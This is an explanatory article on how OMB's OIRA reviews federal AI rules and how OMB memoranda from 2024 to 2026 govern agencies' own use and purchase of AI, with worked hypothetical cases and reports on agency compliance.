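# OIRA's review of AI rules and OMB's memoranda on federal agencies' own use of AI

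## What is the difference between reviewing rules and directing agencies?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the part of the US president's executive office that oversees federal agencies' budgets, management and rules. It shapes AI policy in two ways. One of its offices, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews draft rules that other agencies write for companies and the public. OMB's director also sends agencies memoranda on how they must handle the AI they use and buy. For example, OIRA can review the Department of Transportation's draft safety requirements for self-driving cars, but the department must follow a memorandum if it wants software to screen its own job applicants.

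In 2024 OMB issued two memoranda on federal agencies' AI, M-24-10 on using it and M-24-18 on buying it. On April 3, 2025, after a change of president, OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22. Both replacements were still on OMB's public list of memoranda in mid-2026, along with a newer one, M-26-04, on "unbiased AI principles".

The two functions are easy to confuse because they belong to the same organization and both produce texts about AI risk that repeatedly use the word "must". An older OMB memorandum, M-21-06 of 2020, adds to the confusion because it is about regulating private companies' AI.

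### OMB and three of its offices

Congress created OIRA in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. According to OMB's *Information and Regulatory Affairs*, an archived page from the Biden administration, it is the government's central authority for reviewing executive-branch regulations. It also decides whether agencies may ask the public standard sets of questions, and it oversees statistical and privacy policy. The president appoints its administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. Under Biden, the office had about 45 full-time career staff, with backgrounds mainly in economics, law, policy analysis, statistics and information technology.

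The Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer (CIO) deals with the government's own technology. OMB's *Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer*, another archived page, lists M-24-10 and M-24-18 among that office's memoranda, alongside others on cybersecurity, data centers and keeping TikTok off government devices. When the White House (2025) announced the two memoranda's 2025 replacements, it quoted the office's Greg Barbaccia, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slowness in adopting AI.

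The Office of Federal Procurement Policy handles policy on government purchasing. The U.S. Code (2009) places it inside OMB, under a Senate-confirmed administrator, to give overall direction to procurement policies, regulations, procedures and forms across the government. Jason Miller, then OMB's deputy director for management, told reporters that the office dates from 1974 and is the oldest of OMB's management offices (Government Executive, *White House procurement office marks 50 years*, 2024). M-24-18 and M-25-22 both concern procurement, though the CIO's office listed M-24-18 as one of the CIO's own memoranda.

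The Federal CIO, who heads OMB's electronic-government office, and the head of OIRA hold separate posts in law. The U.S. Code gives each a seat on the council of agency chief information officers, so the two meet and their offices may share information. But a document from one can't be attributed to the other.

### What a rule is, and what a memorandum is

An agency issues a rule, or regulation, under a law, and the rule has legal force for people and companies outside the government. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then publishes a final version. If the draft is "significant", for instance because it has a large economic effect or raises a novel policy issue, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires the agency to send it to OIRA before publishing it. OIRA can press for changes, but the rule still belongs to the agency, which signs it, enforces it and defends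 it in court.

An OMB memorandum is a numbered instruction from OMB's director to the heads of agencies. M-25-21 was the 21st of fiscal year 2025. OMB can issue or withdraw a memorandum quickly. It paused federal grants and loans with M-25-13 on January 27, 2025, and withdrew that memorandum with M-25-14 two days later. M-24-10 lasted a little over a year, until OMB rescinded it in one sentence of M-25-21. By contrast, to repeal a rule, an agency normally has to go through a new rulemaking, with another draft and another round of comments.

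The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and to update it periodically, so a new director cannot drop the subject. The director does have wide discretion over what the memorandum contains.

When OMB published its draft of M-24-10 in November 2023, one commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI that fell short of its requirements. OMB's response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), relied on the 2020 act, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and OMB's older authority to set binding government-wide policy for information technology. For the older authority, it cited the chapter of the US Code that also contains the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that created OIRA. Reviewing rules and directing agencies therefore share some statutory basis,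 even though they serve different purposes.

An OMB memorandum can serve either function. OMB also uses memoranda to instruct agencies on how to regulate. M-25-36, from October 2025, for example, concerns the review of deregulatory actions. A memorandum's function depends on whether its instructions ultimately concern the agency's own conduct or that of the people it regulates.

### Where the texts draw the line

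OMB's memoranda on agencies' own use of AI exclude the regulatory work by which agencies set law or policy for "non-agency uses of AI". The exclusion is in section 2(b)(i) of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued as M-24-10. The same phrase appears in section 1(b) of the appendix to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued as M-25-21. The later administration rewrote much of the earlier one's policy but left this clause almost unchanged, which suggests that the exclusion was never part of the political disagreement.

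Under a footnote in each memorandum, the memorandum "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no rights or obligations for the public. This sentence appears in a passage about what should happen if a court blocks part of the text, so OMB evidently thought litigation possible. An agency's breach of the memorandum therefore does not by itself give a person a legal claim. Other law still applies. OMB explained in its 2024 response that its safeguards add to existing duties, such as the notice that constitutional due process may require.

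In that response, OMB declined a commenter's request that M-24-10 expressly protect everyone in the United States, whatever their citizenship or immigration status. OMB explained that the memorandum regulates agencies, so its scope does not depend on who is affected. OMB also declined a request to extend the safeguards to state and local governments that run federally funded programs.

By contrast, M-21-06, OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), covers AI "developed and deployed outside of the Federal government" and puts government use "outside the scope". *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, criticized other aspects of the memorandum but called its scope reasonable. Russell Vought signed both M-21-06 in 2020 and M-25-21 in 2025 as OMB director. A footnote in M-25-21 refers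 agencies that are thinking about private-sector AI to M-21-06, and the two memoranda do not overlap.

M-24-10 and M-25-21 do not cover an agency's examination of a company's AI tool to find out whether the tool breaks the law, because the tool is the target. They do apply if the agency then uses the same tool to investigate somebody else. Neither memorandum covers test methods that an agency develops for general use, or AI that is part of a national security system, which other policies govern.

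The table sets the two functions side by side.

| | A rule that OIRA reviews | An OMB memorandum on agencies' AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The regulating agency; OIRA reviews the draft | OMB, over its director's signature |
| Who must obey | The people and companies that the rule covers | Federal agencies, including independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission |
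| Legal basis | A law that empowers the agency to regulate; Executive Order 12866 for the review | The AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act, executive orders and OMB's general authority over information technology |
| Public comment | Normally yes, under the Administrative Procedure Act | It varies: OMB took comments on the draft of M-24-10, while the announcement of the 2025 memoranda mentions none |
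| Who enforces | The regulating agency, and the courts | Each agency's own Chief AI Officer and leadership, with OMB overseeing |
| What happens on a breach | Penalties or orders under the law behind the rule | The agency must stop the non-compliant use or, in some cases, obtain a waiver; no fixed penalty |

The comment period on M-24-10 was a consultation about how the government would run itself, though it looked much like rulemaking. OMB received 208 written submissions between November 2 and December 5, 2023, and changed the text in response, for example by giving agencies four more months to comply. The draft also appeared on Regulations.gov, the website where agencies collect comments on rules.

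The functions differ most in practice in how they are enforced. A company that breaks a rule faces an independent regulator, while an agency that breaks a memorandum answers first to its own Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for carrying the memorandum out. Under M-25-21, that officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and, as far as the law allows, publish a summary. In 2023, some commenters wanted stricter enforcement, with budget approvals depending on compliance. OMB answered that it had "multiple methods" of oversight and would not commit in advance to using that one.

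Reporting is the most visible method in the documents. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), for instance, requires agencies' chief information officers to report approved contracts to the Federal CIO's office.

Two cases from 2026 show how much room this leaves agencies. The Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that AI used for hiring is in that category when its output is a principal basis for the decision, so the advice depends on whether AI that "supports" an evaluation meets that test. In October, the Department of Homeland Security updated its internal AI directive to let its Chief AI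 Officer waive any requirement in it, including the prohibitions on certain uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that experts were alarmed. A department's directive cannot loosen OMB's conditions for waivers, but the same official grants exceptions from the department's policy and applies OMB's, which is a weaker check than an outside regulator.

### A diagnostic tool in a veterans' hospital

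In a hypothetical case, a company sells software that reads chest scans and marks likely tumors. The Department of Veterans Affairs wants to use it in one of its hospitals, where doctors will rely on the results when deciding whom to send for a biopsy.

This is an agency's own use of AI, so M-25-21 applies. It lists patient diagnosis among the purposes that OMB presumes to be "high-impact". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. (M-24-10 listed medical diagnosis twice, once for effects on safety and once for effects on rights.) The department must therefore apply the memorandum's minimum practices, such as testing the software before deployment and assessing its likely impact. If the company will not share its code, the department can query the software and observe the results, or give the company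 evaluation data to run through it. If the tool does not meet the minimum practices, the hospital must stop using it unless the Chief AI Officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum places no duty on the company. The department can pass requirements on through the contract, but the company can refuse them and lose the sale. The memorandum also does not apply to a private hospital that runs the same software on the same kind of scan.

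Now suppose the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, drafts a rule requiring makers of diagnostic AI to re-test their products after every major update. If the draft is significant, it goes to OIRA before publication. OIRA gives other interested agencies a chance to comment, and these may well include Veterans Affairs, which buys such tools. The company can comment too once the draft is public. When the rule takes effect, the company must follow it for every product the rule covers, whether the customer is a veterans' hospital or the private one. If the company doesn't comply, the FDA can act against it under the law that authorizes the rule.

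In the veterans' hospital, both sets of obligations apply, but to different parties. The maker must do the re-testing the FDA requires, and the department must assess how the tool performs on its own patients and when its doctors use it. M-25-21 has no provision for the department to skip that assessment because the maker has satisfied the FDA. OMB rejected a similar shortcut in 2024, when commenters asked it to fold the AI safeguards into FedRAMP, the government's security approval program for cloud services. It refused because the risk depends on the use. A program that summarizes text needs different testing when it summarizes news articles than when it reviews applications for veterans' benefits.

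M-25-21 does not apply to the FDA's work of writing the rule or examining the company's software for violations. But if the FDA installs its own AI system to help decide which manufacturers to inspect, the memorandum covers that system, and the FDA is in the same position as the hospital.

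## How does OIRA review a rule about AI?

OIRA reviews a rule about diagnostic software or AI chips the same way it reviews a rule about air bags. In 1981, Ronald Reagan gave OIRA the job of reviewing the substance of rules, and in 1993 Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 limited that review to significant rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, a history from 2011, counted nearly 2,800 reviews in 1981 and between 500 and 700 a year from 1994.

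The most detailed recent account of the procedure is *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025). In it, Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, explained the procedure to agencies that had never been through it. OMB issued the guidance as M-25-24.

### From draft to decision

For the hypothetical FDA rule that would make companies re-test diagnostic AI after every major update, the FDA would first send OIRA a list of its planned rules, marking those it thinks are significant. The OIRA analyst who deals with the FDA, called a desk officer, would reply within 10 business days with a decision or further questions. The FDA's opinion on whether a rule is significant does not bind OIRA.

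A draft is significant if it may do any of the following:

- have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm the economy, a sector of it, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or state, local or tribal governments
- interfere with what another agency is doing or planning
- materially change the budgetary impact of benefits, grants, fees or loans
- raise novel legal or policy issues

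An AI rule can easily meet the last test even if it costs little. If a draft meets none of the tests, the agency can publish it without OIRA review.

Joe Biden raised the threshold from $100 million to $200 million in April 2023 with Executive Order 14094. Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, which restored the $100 million threshold. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), its public list for July 19 of that year, uses the restored figure. The threshold mostly determines how much economic analysis the agency must do, since a rule below it can still be significant. The same list includes a final rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight, marked as not economically significant.

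Once OIRA calls the draft significant, the FDA submits the full text, which its own officials must already have approved, and its analysis of costs and benefits. The desk officer sends both to other interested agencies, White House policy councils and legal offices. These reviewers check whether the rule fits the law and the president's priorities and whether the analysis is sound. The FDA responds to their comments and revises the draft, sometimes over several rounds.

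All of these exchanges go through OIRA, and officials are not allowed to share them outside the executive branch, even with Congress. Clark expects these exchanges to largely replace the comments that agencies file on each other's proposals during the public comment period. If Veterans Affairs objected that the re-testing rule would make its scanners too expensive, the public might never find out.

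For the cost-benefit analysis, the FDA must compare the rule with a baseline, its best prediction of what would happen without the rule. Some manufacturers would re-test anyway, so the FDA cannot count their testing as a cost of the rule or the tumors it catches as a benefit. The baseline must also account for how the market will develop, which is hard to predict for a technology that changes as fast as AI. If the rule is economically significant, the agency must also quantify, where feasible, the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as re-testing only after the largest updates. It reports money values at discount rates of 3% and 7% a year and describes in words what it can't quantify.

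While the review is open, anyone outside the government can ask for a meeting. Officials listen and may ask questions, but they do not reveal the government's discussions. OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure* explains that the office publishes the date, subject and participants of each meeting, along with any documents the participants hand over. The log of reviews is also public, but the drafts are not. After the rule is published, people can ask OIRA for the draft the agency first submitted and compare it with the published version. Even so, the Congressional Research Service listed the "sometimes unseen influence" of regulated companies among the persistent criticisms of the process.

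Under the order, OIRA should normally finish its review within 90 calendar days. Many reviews take less time, but some take far longer. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on credit ratings, which OIRA received on September 8, 2025, was still listed as pending in July 2026, more than ten months later.

A review usually ends with OIRA clearing the draft, with or without changes. OIRA can also return it for reconsideration, for example because the analysis is poor or the rule conflicts with the president's policies. It normally explains a return in a public letter, which Clark describes as a last resort. The agency can also withdraw the draft. The log records a withdrawal as the agency's request, but the Congressional Research Service noted that OIRA can encourage agencies to withdraw, so the log doesn't show who first suggested it. If OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it for public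 comment and then sends the final version to OIRA for a second review.

OIRA's influence on a rule's text varies. In 2003 Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office, studied 85 rules and found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third of them. Most often, though, OIRA had suggested changes to the explanatory introduction. OIRA can also act before a draft exists by sending an agency a "prompt letter" that suggests a problem for the agency to consider.

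### What M-21-06 adds for AI

Executive Order 12866 tells reviewers nothing about AI in particular. M-21-06 does. Trump asked for it in Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, on American leadership in AI, and wanted it within 180 days. OMB took nearly 21 months, as FedScoop (2020) reported. The memorandum leaves out the government's own use of AI and gives agencies ten principles for regulating everyone else's:

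1. Public trust: promote reliable AI, because people will not adopt what they do not trust.
2. Public participation: let people comment, especially where AI uses information about individuals.
3. Scientific integrity and information quality: use good evidence, and be open about an application's strengths and weaknesses.
4. Risk assessment and management: decide which risks are acceptable instead of trying to remove them all.
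5. Benefits and costs: compare AI with the system it would replace, including the kinds of error each makes.
6. Flexibility: set standards for performance, since detailed technical designs will soon be out of date.
7. Fairness and non-discrimination: consider whether AI would add to unlawful discrimination or reduce it.
8. Disclosure and transparency: consider whether people need to know that AI is in use, and whether existing rules already see to that.
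9. Safety and security: pay attention to both throughout an AI system's development and use.
10. Interagency coordination: work with other agencies through OIRA's review.

OIRA is the coordinator under the tenth principle in M-21-06 and must let every affected or interested agency comment on a significant AI-related draft. OIRA already did this under Executive Order 12866, so the memorandum gave it an explicit role in AI policy but no new power over AI rules.

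The memorandum discourages regulation. OMB told agencies not to take a "precautionary approach" that holds AI to a standard no system could meet, and to consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. It also told them to compare the risk of using an AI application with the risk of not using it. For example, if diagnostic software misses some tumors but fewer than radiologists do, the rules should permit it by default. OMB also suggested alternatives to rules, including guidance, voluntary standards and pilot programs that exempt a company from existing regulations.

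The Brookings commentary on the memorandum argued that it "downplays important AI harms". The text partly supports that criticism. OMB acknowledged risks to privacy, civil liberties and safety, and warned in an appendix that an AI application may pursue its goals in ways people did not intend. For higher-risk applications, it told agencies to consider back-up systems and ways of detecting failures. But OMB repeatedly warned against regulating too much and gave no equivalent warning about regulating too little, so an agency could cite many passages in the memorandum to justify leaving a serious harm unaddressed.

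M-21-06 also required agencies with regulatory powers to send OIRA a plan by May 17, 2021 and post it online. Each plan had to list the agency's legal authority over AI, the information about AI that it collects from companies, the barriers to AI in its existing rules, and any new rules under consideration. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University reported in December 2022 that 88% of the agencies they examined had not published a plan.

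### Bringing in the independent regulators

OMB addressed M-21-06 to independent regulatory agencies as well as ordinary departments, but at the time it could not check the independent agencies' rules against the memo. Reagan's and Clinton's executive orders had both exempted these agencies from regulatory review. Several of them have some authority over commercial AI, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

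Trump ended independent regulators' exemption from OIRA review in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies", which changed the definition of "agency" in Executive Order 12866 to include them. The order kept the exemption for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not for its regulation of banks. OMB's memorandum M-25-24, dated April 17, 2025, gave the agencies until April 21 to comply fully. By July 2026 OIRA was reviewing drafts from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

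The change is awkward for agencies run by several commissioners, because the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires them to deliberate in public. Clark relied on a 2019 Justice Department opinion that concluded discussions between OIRA and a commission's staff or chairman would not normally count as a meeting under that law. He advised commissions to adopt any changes from the review in a single vote at the end, to avoid revealing confidential exchanges. Someone following a trade commission rule on AI would then see the result of the negotiation with OIRA, but not the steps that led to it.

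In March 2024, OMB had already applied M-24-10 to independent regulators' own use of AI. For about a year, the Federal Trade Commission had to follow OMB's instructions on its own use of AI but could write rules on companies' AI without sending them to OIRA.

### The proposal to make AI developers report

In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which led to both M-24-10 and a proposed rule from the Commerce Department. The Commerce proposal went through rulemaking because, unlike M-24-10, it would have placed a continuing duty on companies.

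The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, released the proposal on September 9, 2024. BIS presented it in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defense. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The same duty would apply to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. BIS would then send questions about the company's training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The company would have 30 days to answer.

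BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about the industries that support national defense "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". BIS had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and the rule would have made this one-time survey a regular obligation.

BIS stated in the notice that the proposal was a significant regulatory action under Executive Order 12866. It did not specify which test the proposal met, but the reason was most likely novelty, since the cost was almost certainly too low to qualify. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. An agency may not publish a significant draft until OIRA has finished reviewing it, which implies that OIRA finished before September 2024.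 But the notice does not include the dates of the review or describe what changed.

OIRA had a second role here because BIS needed paperwork clearance to ask companies for information. BIS planned to rely on an approval it already held for surveys of defense-related industries, and argued that the extra hours did not require a new burden estimate.

Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In his next order on AI (Federal Register, 2025), he told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. BIS's proposal appears to have gone no further. In June 2026 Trump took a different approach to the same problem, signing an order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive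 order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

### A chip rule that OIRA logged and Commerce withdrew

A 2026 rule left a clearer record. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion framework, a rule on worldwide access to advanced AI chips. BIS wanted to replace it. Executive Order 12866 exempts rules on foreign affairs from OIRA review, but not rules on exporting non-defense goods, so OIRA can review chip controls.

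BIS submitted a final rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation," to OIRA on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it 15 days later, on March 13. In its published agenda of planned rules, the government had promised "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft looks stricter than that. It would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

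OIRA's entry marks the rule "Withdrawn" and gives no reason, as BTW Media pointed out in *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. A US official added little, telling Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft" (Freifeld, 2026). Other agencies had been reading it for two weeks, so one of them may have objected, or the White House may have, or Commerce may have changed its mind. The withdrawal left the existing chip controls in force.

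BIS issued another, narrower rule on November 15, 2026, covering remote access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries. It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. BIS (2026) did not mention OIRA in its announcement, but described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. By BIS's account, other parts of the executive branch wrote this rule rather than just commenting on an agency's draft.

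## What did the 2024 memoranda require, and what did their 2025 replacements change?

The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to keep a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. After each new version, and every two years until 2036, each agency must publish either a plan for complying or a statement that it uses no AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with its memorandum.

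Biden's Executive Order 14110 required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers and OMB to write the guidance, which it issued as M-24-10 on March 28, 2024 and M-24-18 on September 24. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) pointed out, did not address what agencies had already done under it, so both memoranda stayed in force. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required OMB to revise them to fit a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in a summary by the law firm Akin, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

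OMB could not withdraw the memoranda without replacing them, because both acts still applied. The Chief AI Officers and the minimum practices came from Biden's order and M-24-10, not from either act, so the Trump administration kept them by choice.

### What M-24-10 required

Each agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer. The largest agencies also needed a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, that met at least twice a year. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and flag the risky ones.

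OMB defined two kinds of risky use. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on a particular person's or organization's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed 14 purposes that it presumed to be rights-impacting, such as screening tenants, and 14 that it presumed to be safety-impacting, such as running the safety systems of dams.

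Before using AI of either kind, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review it at least once a year, train its operators and make sure humans could intervene. It also had to tell people when a service they were dealing with relied on AI likely to affect them.

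Rights-impacting AI came with further duties. The agency had to:

- check whether the system worked worse for some demographic groups, and reduce disparities that were unlawful or harmful
- consult the communities affected
- notify people when the AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits
- offer a human review to anyone who contested the result
- let people opt out in favor of a human, where practicable

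Many of these duties had exceptions. For example, an agency did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that it used only to detect fraud or investigate crimes.

The practices were due by December 1, 2024, though OMB could give an agency up to a year longer for a particular system. OMB replaced the memorandum four months after that deadline and gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the new practices.

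### What M-25-21 kept and what it changed

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officers | One in each agency | Kept, with a slightly lower minimum grade in small agencies |
| Governance boards | In the largest agencies, meeting at least twice a year | Kept, with no minimum number of meetings |
| Inventories | Yearly and public | Kept |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
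| Impact assessment and testing | Before use | Kept; the assessment must also cover costs and carry the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with "periodic" human review |
| Human oversight and training | Required | Kept |
| Appeals | For rights-impacting AI | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Notice to people affected | Required | Dropped |
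| Opting out | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Dropped, except in pilots, when possible |
| Equity | Test for disparities between groups and reduce them | Dropped; the assessment must still cover effects on civil rights |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Give users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt, on conditions |
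| Waivers | From the Chief AI Officer | Same test, in the same words |

M-24-10 entitled only people affected by rights-impacting AI to a human review. By merging the two categories, M-25-21 extended this protection to people affected by any high-impact AI. However, the new definition is narrower in that it leaves out harm to the climate or the environment. OMB also removed several uses from the list that agencies must presume are covered, including protecting voting infrastructure, detecting emotions and advising on child custody. Agencies must still treat these uses as high-impact if they meet the definition, but no longer have to presume that they do.

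OMB also changed what triggers the presumption. M-24-10 applied it to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, while M-25-21 applies it only to AI that serves as "a principal basis" for the decision. M-24-10's definitions already included that second phrase, so an agency could argue that a tool fell outside them. But it had to make that argument for any tool with significant influence, and only the Chief AI Officer could accept it, after a documented risk assessment and with a report to OMB within 30 days. Now an "appropriate agency official" can make that decision and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the decision, and OMB can ask to see it.

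M-25-21 also moves decisions down the hierarchy by requiring agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. These officials know the work well but also have a reason to want the tool approved. As a check, an agency reviewer who did not help develop the AI must comment on the impact assessment before the official signs.

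A pilot program is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. OMB did not define "limited". People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption could matter a lot, because nearly 60% of the federal AI uses whose stage is known were in a pilot or had not yet been deployed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

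### The memoranda on buying AI

The first procurement memorandum, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024), gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to bring contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into line with M-24-10. For other AI, it covered contracts from solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, and renewals after that date. OMB rescinded the memorandum on April 3, 2025, 11 days after that coverage began.

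M-25-22, which replaced M-24-18, applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to later renewals. For almost six months before then, neither memorandum covered most new AI contracts.

M-24-18 and M-25-22 both aim to stop agencies from becoming dependent on a single supplier, and both exempt common products with minor AI features, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) adds a policy of buying American AI where the law allows. It also tells agencies to bar suppliers permanently from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent, which M-24-10 had recommended in weaker terms. When an agency evaluates a system independently, the supplier should not have access to the test data. M-24-18 had special provisions for generative AI and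 biometric systems, whereas M-25-22 says separate "playbooks" will cover them.

OMB added to the purchasing requirements on December 11, 2025 with M-26-04, which carries out another Trump order, Executive Order 14319. It sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every new solicitation or order for such a model must include contract terms on the principles. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable. They had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public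 trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

M-26-04 concerns the qualities of a model's answers, however the agency uses the model, while the safeguards in M-25-21 depend on the use. A chatbot that drafts press releases needs the contract terms in M-26-04 but probably not the impact assessment in M-25-21. For an older statistical model that scores benefit claims, an agency may need the impact assessment but not the contract terms.

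### Hiring and the "principal basis" test

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave agencies hiring advice that shows how the test works. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM explained that federal hiring took an average of 87 days, against a target of 80, and that it thought agencies were being "overly cautious" about the standard.

OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) explains how an agency decides whether a use is high-impact. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes "pre-employment screening", so an agency must treat AI that screens résumés as high-impact unless it can show that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. OPM's test is what "in fact supplies the justification". Suppose the software pulls the relevant facts from an application and summarizes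 them against the job's requirements. The use is not high-impact if an official then reads the whole application and decides on that evidence, because the application justifies the decision. If the official merely approves the summary, the software's output is a principal basis and the minimum practices apply.

OPM applies the same reasoning to AI that scores or ranks candidates. A tool can avoid being classed as high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers, and certifies the result on that basis. If nobody can trace the scores this way, the tool is probably high-impact, even if a human approves them.

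OPM consulted OMB on the advice, but the views are OPM's, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. OPM's reading is plausible because M-25-21 states that AI can be part of a process on the list without being a principal basis for the decision. But M-25-21 also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so an official might rely on both the application and the summary. A footnote in M-25-22 paraphrases the test as "the primary basis", which makes it look stricter than it is.

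Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to their treatment of applicant evaluations. He told FedScoop that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not receive the label. Under M-24-10, significant influence would have been enough to trigger the presumption.

Under OPM's conditions, the official must review the entire application, the agency must check the software's accuracy by sampling, and someone must document the decision that the use is not high-impact. But the software saves the most time when officials don't read everything. An official with hundreds of applications may start to rely on the summaries, which would make the use high-impact by OPM's own test. The agency would notice only if it checked how its staff were working.

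### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI by April 3, 2026. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. It had one high-impact use left, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

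Other agencies' inventories were less reassuring. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and reclassified them as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update. Homeland Security was in a partial shutdown at the time, but it was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

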